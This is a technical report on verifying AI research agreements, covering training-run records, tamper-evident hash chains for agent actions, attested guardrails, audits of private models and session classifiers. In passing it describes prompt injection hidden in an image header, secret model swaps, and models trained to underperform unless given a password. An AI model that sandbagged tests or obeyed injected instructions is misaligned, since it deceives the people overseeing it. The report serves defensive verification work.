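Liang and colleagues' own system is much faster, but it proves only how well a finished model predicts test text, not how the operator trained it. The operator commits to the model's weights, the auditor then picks the text, and the operator proves the model's score on it. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, based on the combined times from separate tests of the main components.

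Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs could work for the largest runs if they covered only random samples. In their design from June 2026, the operator commits to everything before the run, the GPUs hash intermediate results as they train, and a device on the network independently hashes the traffic between machines. The auditor then asks for proofs about randomly chosen steps. The researchers estimate that the extra work during training would add 2–10% to the cost of a 405-billion-parameter run, mostly to make the GPUs' results exactly repeatable. Nobody has built the system. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems, including reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading models use both.

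For the next few years, then, a verifier will probably have to choose between trusting protected hardware and recomputing samples.

### What a research record still needs

PAL\*M's training report would leave a verifier with several questions about a suspicious run, including how much computing it used. A common rule of thumb puts the FLOP of a training run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that rule, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads 4 million tokens per step has used 9.6×10²¹ FLOP after 50,000 steps, just below the level at which the draft treaty would require permission. After 60,000 steps it has used 1.15×10²², which is above that level. The configuration may contain a planned number of steps, but a program can stop early, and an operator can resume the run from its last checkpoint. The record therefore needs to include the number of steps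 the program completed.

The other missing items could hide violations too:

| Item | Gap in PAL\*M's definitions | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | No operation lists it as an input | Digest of the program that scores the model's attempts; if another model does the scoring, the digest of its weights and prompt |
| Starting checkpoint | An input to fine-tuning, but not to training | Digest of the initial weights, and the report on the run that produced them |
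| Hyperparameters | Covered only if they are in the configuration | Digest of the final values, including defaults, overrides and the sampling seed |
| Step count | No operation lists the steps completed as an output | Steps completed, and total FLOP including earlier runs |
| Number of chips | The GPU's token describes the attached GPU | A run identifier shared by all the machines, with a report from each |

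Reward code matters most for reinforcement learning. With the same starting model, settings and tasks, one scoring program could reward polite answers and another could reward faster training algorithms. An operator can put approved scoring programs in the measured image. If the programs arrive with the tasks, the CVM should hash them before running them. The model's attempts often come from separate inference machines, so the training report should also include digests of those attempts that the verifier can match to the machines that generated them.

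Binding the starting checkpoint to a run prevents an operator from splitting a banned run into several permitted ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include the initial weights in the commitment that the operator publishes before training. The operator also publishes a maximum number of FLOP, and every later proof must include a running total below that maximum. Measured training code in a CVM could enforce the limit with much less overhead by adding up the FLOP after each step and stopping at the maximum. To enforce it across several runs, the code would have to refuse any starting checkpoint without an attested total from the previous run.

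## Recording what an agent reads, calls and executes

An operator can hash the data and settings of a training run before the run starts. Doing the same for an agent is harder, because most of what determines its behavior doesn't exist before it starts working. The program that runs the agent's loop is ordinary measured code, and the operator can commit to the weights and the system prompt. But the agent's plan, the code it writes, the pages it reads and the replies of outside models all arrive as data while it works.

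### What the loop leaves open

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, write one step of the loop as a function. The language model, which they call the core, takes the transcript so far and returns some text and a list of tool calls:

`(text, calls) = Core(transcript)`

The surrounding program carries out the calls, adds the text and the results to the transcript, and runs the core again.

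An agent with fixed weights and a fixed system prompt can still make different calls, because the result of each call becomes part of its next input. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, warn that an attacker could take over a scientific agent with instructions hidden in the header of an image file. An operator could also deliberately use a file to direct the agent. For example, a user's prompt to "follow the notes in plan.txt" looks harmless even if the file describes a banned experiment.

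The same input can also produce different outputs. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server usually picks one at random. Sokolov (2026) explains in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a third party therefore can't rerun the model on the recorded input and expect the same output. They would need the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. They would also need the same numerical software and hardware, because parallel additions round differently when their order changes. A record of an agent's work therefore has to include the model's outputs as well as its inputs.

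### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers and blocks any that break a rule. People who use an agent online normally have to take the developer's word that its guardrail is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, present a way for the developer to prove it while keeping the agent private:

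1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts the wrapper in a TEE, which measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. A user sends a message. The wrapper passes it to the agent and applies the guardrail to the agent's work.
4. The TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and `H(input || response)`.
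5. The user compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and rehashes the input and response.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. OpenClaw can reach a language model only through a small server inside the enclave. The server applies the guardrail to each input, tool call and output, and forwards model requests to GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's ordinary interface.

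The researchers tested the proofs by tampering with them. Changing one line of the guardrail's code altered the measurement in all 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the report invalidated the signature in all 100 trials, and changing the response caused a digest mismatch in all 100. Running in the enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25–38% slower. Each report took another 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to check. The enclave has to hold the whole system in memory, so it needed a machine that cost 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for an ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw.

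These proofs cover less than an agreement would need. The digest includes the input and the response but none of the agent's steps in between. If an agent ran experiments for an hour and then answered "Done", the digest would cover only the request and that word. In the public demonstration, a Telegram bot, the digest also leaves out the input, so a developer could present a genuine answer as the response to a different question. The design also requires trusting Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly. TDX and SEV-SNP don't require trust in the hypervisor, and they would better suit an operator that owns its data center.

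The guardrail can also be wrong. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, on a public set of chat messages. Of the messages it flagged, 59% were unsafe, and it found 54% of all the unsafe messages. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also practice against a private copy until something gets through. Jin and colleagues insist that proof that a guardrail ran is not proof of safety and that nobody should advertise it as such. A classifier for banned research with the same detection rate would miss nearly half of it, even though every report would still verify.

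### Commands inside the enclave

In this design, the wrapper and the agent share an enclave, and the developer loads the agent after the measurement. If the agent can run arbitrary commands there, it may be able to stop the guardrail or request a signed report for text the guardrail never checked, and the measurement would stay the same. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only prompts and other non-executable text after the measurement, and removing every vulnerability from the wrapper.

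A coding agent has to run commands, so its recorder needs stronger protection. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which uses a feature of AMD's processors to divide one CVM into privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the code that handles storage, the network, policies and logs runs at the next, and the agents run at the lowest. The processor stops agents from reading or changing memory that belongs to higher levels.

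Omega's agents also have no direct access to the disk or the network. They must send every model request, tool call and message to another agent through a program called the orchestrator, which checks the request against a policy and logs what happened. An agent can then run any command in its own sandbox without gaining access to the log. Putting each agent in its own CVM would also separate them, but Bodea and colleagues found that a CVM took about 18 seconds to start.

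### A record for every step

The recorder has to sit between the agent and everything the agent uses. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) describes a wrapper of this kind, which signs a receipt for each tool call. For a research agreement, the recorder should write an entry for every step of the loop, with at least these fields:

| Field | What it holds | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
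| Previous digest and step number | Digest of the entry before | To notice a missing entry |
| Model | Digests of the weights and any adapter, plus the sampling settings | An agent can switch models between steps |
| Full context | Digest of the exact text sent to the model | It includes files, pages and messages that the user's prompt leaves out |
| Output | The model's text and tool calls | Nobody can reliably recompute them |
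| Tool and arguments | The tool's name and everything passed to it | The program may change a call before carrying it out |
| Generated code | Digest of each script or command before it runs | It is a new program that the launch measurement doesn't cover |
| Result | What the tool returned, including errors | It becomes part of the next context |
| Time | Reading from a clock that the host can't set | To match the step with the chips' activity |

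Existing logs record less. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a log that records the agent, model, time, tool, and a digest of the tool's arguments. It doesn't yet include digests of the prompt, the model's reasoning or its output. A verifier could use the log to establish that the agent ran a command, but not what the agent had read that led it to do so.

The digests are commitments, so the operator also has to keep the text. It can store new text once and rebuild any earlier context from it. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript. The program sends the whole transcript to the model every time, 10.1 million tokens in total, but only 200,000 of them are new. Many agents also summarize old parts of the transcript to save space, so the recorder has to treat each summary as new text. The recorder should also salt the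 digests, since someone could guess a short command such as `python train.py` as easily as a short system prompt.

The recorder has to save each script the model generates, because nobody can supply a reference value for code that has just been written. Linux's file measurement log may catch a script that the agent saves to disk, if the logging policy covers it. It won't catch code that the agent enters into a running Python session, because that code never becomes a file. A recorded script can also download or write another program, so the sandbox should send every network connection and every newly started program through the recorder. Otherwise, the record could contain a harmless script but omit the program it fetched.

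### A three-step hash chain

Suppose a coding agent does three things. It reads an invoicing program, then writes and runs a test of a new optimizer, then corrects the invoicing program. The recorder links the entries as it writes them:

`E1 = H(0 || record 1)`
`E2 = H(E1 || record 2)`
`E3 = H(E2 || record 3)`

The operator deletes record 2 to hide the optimizer test. A verifier who replays the remaining records calculates E1 and then `H(E1 || record 3)`, which doesn't equal E3. The verifier can therefore detect the deletion, provided they have a trustworthy copy of E3.

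Without one, the operator can give the verifier `H(E1 || record 3)` as the final digest, and the two remaining records form a consistent chain. Signing the entries doesn't help if the operator holds the signing key. ATI signs its log with the organization's own key, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that whoever has that key could write an alternative history. Under a research agreement, the key should exist only inside the CVM, where measured code controls it.

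Deleting records from the end is easier. Suppose the optimizer test came last and the operator removes it. The remaining records lead to E2, which was the latest digest until the test was recorded, and the operator may even have a genuine signed report containing E2. When Nguyen and Husain tested their log, its checker caught every change to an entry's contents and every forged signature, but it missed the removal of the last entries because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

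On Intel's hardware, the recorder can extend a runtime register with each entry. A report with a fresh nonce then covers every entry since the machine started. But the operator can switch the machine off after the forbidden step, which clears the register, and claim it crashed one step earlier. Omega numbers its log entries with a trusted counter to detect an operator who restores an old copy of the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes sending digests to a blockchain that the agent's operator doesn't control. In an agreement between two parties, the operator could instead send the latest digest to the verifier every minute. The operator could then remove at most the last minute of work, and with a salt in each record, the digests would reveal little except when the agent was active.

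The recorder should log each call before executing it, then log the result in a separate entry. If it logged the call only afterwards, an operator could cut the power in between and leave the action unrecorded. Each session should also end with an entry that gives the total number of steps, and the operator should have to explain any session without this entry.

Many agents now start other agents that run at the same time, so their actions don't form a single sequence. Omega keeps one ordered log for the whole application. Another solution is to give each new agent its own chain, starting from the digest of the entry that launched it. When the new agent finishes, the recorder copies its last digest into the launching agent's chain. A verifier can then follow every branch and detect a missing one, because its launch entry has no matching final digest.

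### Models and clusters outside the machine

In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, the model ran on OpenAI's servers, outside the enclave. This setup is common, and it leaves the record incomplete. The recorder can't hash weights it never loads, so it can identify the model only by the name the provider gives it.

Grigor and colleagues compare two ways to prove at least what the outside server replied. The first sends the request through a small proxy in a TEE, which forwards the messages and attests to them, but has access to everything in plain text. The second adds an independent notary to the encrypted connection. The agent's computer and the notary each hold part of the connection's secret, so neither can complete the connection alone. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation without seeing it, and the operator can later reveal selected parts.

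In tests with five models, the proxy added at most about 20% to the response time. The notary added 16–77% for the first message, but by the 32nd message calls took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as direct ones, because each request resends the conversation so far. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, took 1.8 seconds directly, 2.0 through the proxy, and 6.6 with a notary at the 32nd message. The researchers also built a trading agent that fetches public prices through the proxy and uses the notary for its private requests to the model.

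Both methods prove what the outside server sent but nothing about the model that produced the text, so they assume that the server behaves as described. The operator can also withhold conversations, or present old ones because the system does not yet protect against replay. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that authenticated fetching of a web page can show that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that it is raining.

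The provider could sign each exchange itself. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes adding a field to existing model interfaces for the provider's signature over digests of the request and the answer. If a gateway rewrites the request, for example to add default settings, it signs a receipt that links the old digest to the new one. When an answer arrives in pieces, AEX links them in a hash chain and requires a signed final entry, so the client can tell if the answer stops early.

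Guan tested AEX on one computer with a simulated provider. All 60 automated tests passed and all 100 benchmark runs verified, with checking typically taking 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. Guan states that AEX doesn't prove which weights the provider used or whether the provider added a hidden prompt. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, which suggests that these omissions are serious. The auditors found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers, and about 46% of the endpoints they tested failed a check of the model's identity.

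The outside model therefore needs its own attestation to support the claim that only approved models ran. If the provider serves the model from a CVM, the recorder can check that machine's report before sending a request and copy the weight digest into the agent's record. Guan suggests a similar combination, with attestation identifying the server and AEX tying it to a particular request and answer.

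An agent that submits a job to another cluster leaves a bigger gap in the record. The record contains the command and the script, but not how many chips ran the script, for how long, or on what data. The measured recorder could refuse to connect to any cluster that doesn't present an acceptable report, and the remote job could start its own chain from the digest of the entry that recorded its launch. Where that isn't possible, the verifier should treat the job as work outside the record, which a later section covers.

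### Checking actions against an approved setup or job

A complete log still has to be compared with something, and designs published in 2026 differ in what they compare it with. Their developers are fairly open about the gaps in these designs.

| Design | What it ties together | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The guardrail's code, the input and the response | That the guardrail judged correctly |
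| AEX | A request and its answer, signed at the provider's interface | Which weights answered, or that no hidden prompt existed |
| Action evidence packages | An action's outcome and the state of the machine | That the same model would give the same output again |
| ATI | An agent's identity, its approved setup and its tool calls | That the host reported the setup honestly |
| AEGIS | An agent's observed activity and the limits of its job | That activity within the limits is harmless |

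An action evidence package is a signed record of what an agent did, who authorized it and how it turned out. Sokolov objects that the agent's own software writes this record, so a dishonest operator can produce a well-formed account of something that never happened. His remedy is to have a Trusted Platform Module sign a statement containing a digest of the outcome, a fresh nonce and a report of what the machine has loaded. In a test with a software imitation of the module, a normal run passed, and the checking program detected a change to the register representing the model, an old statement reused with a new nonce, and a forged outcome paired with a genuine statement.

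Sokolov describes the test as a demonstration of feasibility. The action record was synthetic, the checking program was a simplified stand-in, and the register held a made-up digest instead of a real model's. The test supports the protocol's logic but doesn't show whether the protocol would work against an operator who can open the server.

ATI is for agents that send requests to other organizations. It checks the sender's key and certificate, compares the model, tools and system prompt with approved versions, and then applies rules to each tool call. Nguyen and Husain simulated a federation of eight organizations and ran the attack tests between two of them. They tried 14 kinds of attack, in several wordings, on five models. ATI raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, and legitimate tasks succeeded about as often as before. The checks took 174 microseconds per request.

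The results behind the average varied widely by type of attack. ATI stopped every secret replacement of the model. Without ATI, these replacements always succeeded, because the new model did its job and gave no sign of the change. ATI made no difference against instructions hidden in data, and about half of those attacks failed with or without it. The results also depend on a panel of AI judges, four of which were among the models under test. For a verifier, the main weakness is that the agent's host reports which model is running. ATI can therefore catch an unauthorized change on an honest host, but not a false report from the operator. Measured code in a CVM would have to make the same comparison.

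AEGIS, the system from Li and colleagues, tracks what the agent does to the computer. It is designed for shared research clusters, where an agent has all the permissions of the scientist who started it. Before a job begins, someone writes a profile of what the job needs, such as the folders it may read, the servers it may contact, the programs it may start and the amount of data it may send. A monitor in the operating system's kernel tracks the agent's file, network and program calls. Every second, it sends signed evidence to a central program that compares the activity with the profile and can slow, suspend or end the job.

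Li and colleagues tried four attacks three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them, typically after half a second. In one attack, an agent left data in a shared folder for another to send out, and AEGIS detected this by comparing the activity of both. It raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows with 42 actions. The central program used less than 0.06% of the processor's time, although opening and reading files became 24–28% slower in tests that did nothing else.

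AEGIS reacts after a violation starts, and half a second is long enough to submit a job to another cluster. Li and colleagues also assume that the kernel and monitor are trustworthy. Under an agreement, the measured image would have to include both, and the verifier would have to approve the profiles, because nothing a profile allows counts as a violation.

A profile can restrict a coding agent's tools, but AEGIS could barely distinguish fixing an invoicing program from writing a new optimizer, since both involve opening files in a project folder and starting Python. The difference is in the text of the scripts, so someone has to open the commitments and decide whether that text counts as banned research.

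## Judging what a committed digest stands for

Operators will not want to open every commitment, because the contents may include trade secrets, customers' data or military work. Without the contents, the verifier knows only that the data hasn't changed. Researchers faced a similar problem in 2004, when the computer industry was planning personal computers that would send digests of their software to remote services, such as sellers of digital content.

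### Attesting properties instead of programs

Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, objected that a service receiving these digests would have to analyze every operating system at every patch level. In practice, it would accept a few mainstream products and reject the rest, perhaps including Linux. The digests would also show an attacker which software to target. Services seldom care which software a machine runs, as long as the machine has some property they need, such as keeping programs strictly separate from one another.

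Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a trusted third party examine each configuration and sign a certificate:

`certificate = Sign(third party's key; configuration S, property P)`

In property-based attestation, the machine's security chip checks that the software S actually booted, and then attests only to the property P. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) developed a concrete version.

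In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz wrote that the worst flaw of ordinary attestation is that it certifies which program is running, not how the program behaves. They also noted that it cannot convey anything about the program's input. In their design, the hardware attests to a language runtime, such as Java's, and the runtime checks or enforces properties of the programs it runs. For example, a remote party could require a program to use only an interface that blocks arbitrary network connections.

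Neither property certificates nor semantic attestation works well for private AI models. A property certificate proves that the third party signed something but, as Imamura points out, doesn't prove that anybody inspected anything. Semantic attestation relies on Java code being easy to analyze because the code lists its own classes and data types, but nobody can reliably determine a model's behavior from its weights. People can read prompts and most datasets, but the operator may not want to show them.

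There are three ways to give such a digest a meaning:

- The operator gives the verifier the file.
- A measured program examines the private file and signs a verdict.
- A measured classifier reads the prompts or logs and reports only categories.

The simplest way to judge what a digest stands for is to give the verifier the file, which doesn't have to be public. Under the draft treaty, for example, officials would see all the code and data for mid-sized training runs, so they could compute the reference values themselves. With weights, however, the verifier can only run tests on the file. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, warns that tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, because users often discover new abilities for months after a release.

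### Imamura's attestable audit

Imamura's *Attestable Audit*, from October 2026, is for programs whose owners keep the source code secret. A measured program called the *builder* compiles the source code, and another called the *auditor* checks it. Imamura takes the idea of the builder from earlier work on attestable builds. Both the builder and the auditor must be open to inspection so that the verifier can compute their measurements rather than trust whoever supplied them.

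The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. The operator gives the source code and build settings to the builder, which runs in a TEE. The builder hashes both, compiles the program and obtains a signed report on `(source digest, settings digest, program measurement)`.
2. The operator gives the same source and settings to the auditor, which runs a published set of checks. Its signed report covers `(source digest, settings digest, list of checks, verdict)`.
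3. The operator installs the compiled program and sends both reports to the verifier.
4. The machine running the program proves its own measurement through ordinary attestation.
5. The verifier checks the builder's report, including the builder's own measurement.
6. The verifier does the same for the auditor's report.
7. The verifier checks that both reports contain the same source and settings digests, and that the program measurement in the builder's report equals the one from the running machine.

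Suppose an operator has harmless source code with digest a and forbidden source code with digest b. The operator has the auditor check the harmless code but installs the program built from the forbidden code. The builder's report for that program contains b, so it doesn't match the auditor's report, which contains a. If the operator sends the builder's report for a instead, the program measurement in that report doesn't match the running machine's.

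What the verdict means depends on the checks. A proof checker can establish a theorem about the code, given its stated assumptions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that nothing failed during that test. An agreement could use such checks to establish that no setting turns off the log, or that a training program contains only whitelisted methods. Another language model could review the code, following published instructions. The auditor might not check libraries the program loads from its environment at run time, so the machine's own attestation has to cover those.

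Imamura treats both reports as *confidential computing proofs*, a term from a 2024 article by Mark Russinovich and others. In such a proof, a public program inside a TEE checks some relation between a public value x and a private value w. The attestation report then serves as evidence for the statement

`there is a w for which relation(x, w) holds`

For the audit, w is the source code, and x includes its digest, the list of checks and the verdict. A zero-knowledge proof could do the same without trusted hardware, but proving that a large program was compiled correctly or reviewed by an AI would take far too long. A TEE adds only a roughly constant factor to the running time. Because attacks such as TEE.fail can extract a TEE's signing key, Imamura wants a neutral party to host the builder and auditor, and suggests cloud companies. Rival states might struggle to agree on which cloud company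 is neutral.

The two reports describe finished computations, so they need no nonce, and the operator can reuse them for every machine that runs the program. If the vendor revokes the firmware they relied on, the reports become invalid and the operator must repeat the build and the audit. If the new build produces different bytes, the operator must also reinstall the program on every machine.

Imamura has tested only a small part of this design. The prototype takes a Python script, checks its syntax, runs the Bandit security scanner on it, and produces a valid report from an Intel enclave. It doesn't include the builder or any model weights.

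### Private weights behind an open server

The audit is simpler when the private file is a set of weights, because there is nothing to compile. The auditor runs in a CVM with a GPU, tests the model, and signs a report listing the weight digest, the test and the score. If that digest matches the one from the open-source inference server, the verifier knows how the running model scored without having the weights. Imamura's design works for other private files too, so an auditor could check whether a secret system prompt tells a model to do AI research.

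Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, had already built a working system for testing models this way. It has three stages:

1. If the model is too big for the enclave, a measured program compresses it and attests to the digests of both versions.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model to a new enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and publishes one overall score, with an attestation that binds it to the digests of the model and the test.
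3. A server enclave loads the model only if its digest matches the published one. Each user receives an attestation covering the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The developer never sees the questions and so can't train the model to answer them. The auditor never sees the weights.

The test used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B rounded to 4 bits per weight. It included 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversations. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary machine using the same number of processor cores, and with a GPU running the model at 16 bits.

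| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary CPU. At the measured speeds, a test that needs a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and 83 minutes on the GPU. Most of the slowdown comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with a confidential mode to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. A research agreement would need that improvement, because testing whether a model can do AI research requires long tasks.

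Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer serve the full model and treat the compressed model's score as an approximation. That would be a mistake under an agreement that limits what models can do, because the compressed model may be weaker. Its accuracy in this test was 7.5 percentage points lower, although a smaller context window also contributed. The verifier should require a score for the exact version that is running.

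Matching digests prevent an operator from submitting a weak model for testing and running a stronger one, but they don't help if the model hides its abilities. Harack and colleagues describe a developer that trains a model to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a secret password. The weights are the same with or without the password, so every digest matches. The researchers are not sure that even experts with full access would find such a password. They suggest estimating how capable the full model should be by running the developer's training algorithm on known data in small experiments. Tests can also miss abilities that a model doesn't hide. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

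### Showing only the best audit

An operator can run many audits and show the verifier only the favorable ones. Imamura acknowledges this problem, called selective disclosure. A signed verdict proves the result of one audit, but it doesn't rule out that other audits failed.

An operator can get a passing report for a forbidden model by repeating a single test. A language model's answers vary between runs, so the model may sometimes pass by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing each time, an operator that runs the test 20 times has a `1 − 0.95²⁰`, or 64%, chance of getting at least one pass. The operator can then send that report and delete the others.

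Imamura recommends that verifiers specify which audits they require instead of accepting whatever the operator presents. This prevents an operator from choosing an easy audit, but the operator could still repeat the required one until it passes. To prevent this, the measured auditor could register each run in a log outside the operator's control before the run starts, and refuse to continue until it receives a receipt. A registered run with no verdict would then count as a failure.

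The verifier also needs to know that the operator submitted every relevant model for audit. If the inference servers record each weight digest they load, the verifier can ask for an audit report on every digest in that record. An operator with one harmless model and five dangerous ones then can't satisfy the verifier by auditing only the harmless one.

### Classifying sessions without reading them

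An audit of a model's abilities doesn't show what people used it for. The CVM that runs an agent could also run a classifier that reads each session and reports only a category, such as "ordinary software" or "AI training methods". The verifier would receive the totals for each category, but not the prompts. Harack and colleagues propose something similar, with automated tests, some of them run by AI, checking the input or output of every request.

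The main difficulty is that prohibited sessions are probably rare. Suppose an operator handles one million sessions in a month and 0.1% of them are prohibited. Suppose also that the classifier detects 90% of the prohibited sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These rates are much better than those of the guardrail model described earlier, which missed nearly half of the unsafe messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
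|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about one in 12, so punishing an operator for every flag would be unreasonable. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take one person 1,815 hours, most of a working year.

A verifier who receives only totals can't tell this operator from an innocent one. An operator with no prohibited sessions would get about 10,000 flags, and this operator's violations add only 890. A false alarm rate of 1.09% instead of 1% would add about as many, and nobody is likely to know the rate that precisely for a particular company's customers.

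Grouping the sessions by user helps because a research project usually takes many sessions, and a user with 50 prohibited sessions would get about 45 flags. False alarms fall mostly on people whose permitted work resembles the prohibited kind, such as engineers who train medical models. If false alarms were random, a user with 50 permitted sessions would get one flag every two months, but these people would get more.

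### When the same request serves two projects

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent why a training program crashes after 300 steps and pastes in the function that fails. The agent finds a division by zero and fixes it. The program may be training a model to read X-rays, which the draft treaty would allow, or testing a new training method for general-purpose AI, which the treaty would ban. The function, the question and the answer can be identical in both cases.

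A classifier that reads only this text has to give both sessions the same label, however accurate it is. It can either flag both, wrongly flagging the medical engineer, or flag neither and miss the banned experiment. Harack and colleagues make the same point about software security, where a request to find a vulnerability may come from someone who wants to fix it or exploit it.

More context can sometimes settle the question. The classifier could also read the user's other sessions, the rest of the project's files, and the jobs the user sent to a cluster. Beyond that, the verifier needs project records, such as the proposal, the budget and the reports on results. A dishonest operator can write false records, but it can't easily revise them later if it has to commit to them as it goes. For example, the verifier can check whether a plan committed in March fits the experiments logged in June.

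The verifier can also interview the people involved. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for the United States and China to interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in related areas. It also identifies organizations as high-risk if their projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Scher lists search warrants as a possible way to verify a ban, and a warrant could produce records that the operator didn't volunteer.

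Interviews would work better alongside committed logs. An inspector could ask an engineer what a script was for, then open that week's commitments to check whether the work before and after it fits the answer. The engineer's answer would have to match records that nobody can change anymore.

### What the operator has to reveal

All of this requires access to things operators want to protect. Harack and colleagues think a training algorithm's code may be the most sensitive, because it contains many of a developer's discoveries. Even yes-or-no tests can reveal secrets. For example, a verifier could test the code for one known technique after another, or test whether a military model recognizes a certain camouflage pattern.

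The verifier also has reasons to keep its tests secret. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) explains that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. An operator that has seen the test can prepare a model to pass it without complying with the rule it is meant to check.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides inspect and monitor, preferably in a third country. The operator's own machines produce commitments as they work, and the operator later opens them inside the neutral data center. Programs there test the original data, and only the agreed results leave the building. Each side can review the other's code before it runs and can keep some of its own data hidden. The operator may refuse a test that would expose too much, but other states might treat refusing a reasonable test as a sign of cheating.

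The operator doesn't have to bring everything. The verifier can choose a random sample of sessions after the operator has committed to all of them, much as AFTUNE's client chooses blocks of a training run. In the example with one million sessions, the verifier would have to open about 3,000 random sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one prohibited one:

`1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95`

The verifier could reach the same 95% after opening just 35 sessions if it chose only from the flagged ones. A classifier whose flags cannot prove a violation can therefore still save the operator from revealing thousands of sessions. The verifier should also open some unflagged sessions, because the operator may have learned to evade the classifier. This assumes that whoever reads the sessions can recognize prohibited work, which may require the project records too.

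People may have to do some of this reading. Harack and colleagues suggest letting human assessors see selected data inside the neutral data center and send out only one bit per judgment, indicating compliance or non-compliance. Assessors can't be made to forget what they saw, so the operator would want further protection. The researchers mention banning assessors from working for any government or major AI company for some years. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live and work in isolated facilities for years, which the researchers consider unworkable in most situations.

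Some of the technology already exists. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization. Harack thinks current confidential computing is probably good enough for checking commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. The neutral data center is meant for those cases, but it is still a proposal. The research that Harack and colleagues call for includes a plan for building one.

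Commitments also let the parties delay disclosure until a secret has lost its value. Harack and colleagues suggest that developers register a digest of each training algorithm and publish the algorithm some years later, when open-source methods have probably caught up. An agreement could treat project records and session logs the same way. Disclosure after several years would come too late to stop a dangerous project, so the verifier would still need classifiers and random checks in the meantime. But an operator that labels a banned experiment as medical research would know the date when inspectors will read the original files.

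## Checking for work that left no record

An operator could also leave the banned experiment out of the files altogether. Signed reports and hash chains protect the records of work that passed through a measured recorder, but they contain nothing about work that bypassed it.

### A second virtual machine

Suppose a server has eight GPUs. The operator attaches seven of them to a CVM running the approved inference server and keeps every log the verifier asked for. It then starts a second virtual machine on the same host, attaches the eighth GPU, and runs the banned experiment there. The hardware isolates the two machines, so the software in the first can't detect the second, and the first machine's attestation reports are the same whether or not the second exists. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting one deployment and monitoring a whole chip a "gaping hole" in plans to use TEEs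 to verify agreements.

The operator has other places to hide work:

- A server in the next rack may never send a report, and a verifier who doesn't know about it won't ask for one.
- The operator can shut the CVM down at midnight, give its GPUs to another virtual machine until morning, and say that demand was low.
- A job that took 800 chip-hours can go into the log as 1,000.
- A whole data center may be missing from the operator's declaration.

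Requiring a report from every GPU would help with the first server. Each H100 has its own key, so a verifier with a full list of GPUs could check that an approved CVM holds each GPU. But the operator could still move a GPU between reports, and the method depends on the hardware keys being secure.

### Accuracy and completeness

A record is accurate if the work happened as described. A set of records is complete if no other relevant work took place. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the US think tank RAND, divide verification in a similar way. By their reasoning, "no prohibited research took place" follows only if four things are true:

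1. The declared work happened as declared.
2. The declared work was permitted.
3. The declared machines did no other work.
4. There are no undeclared machines.

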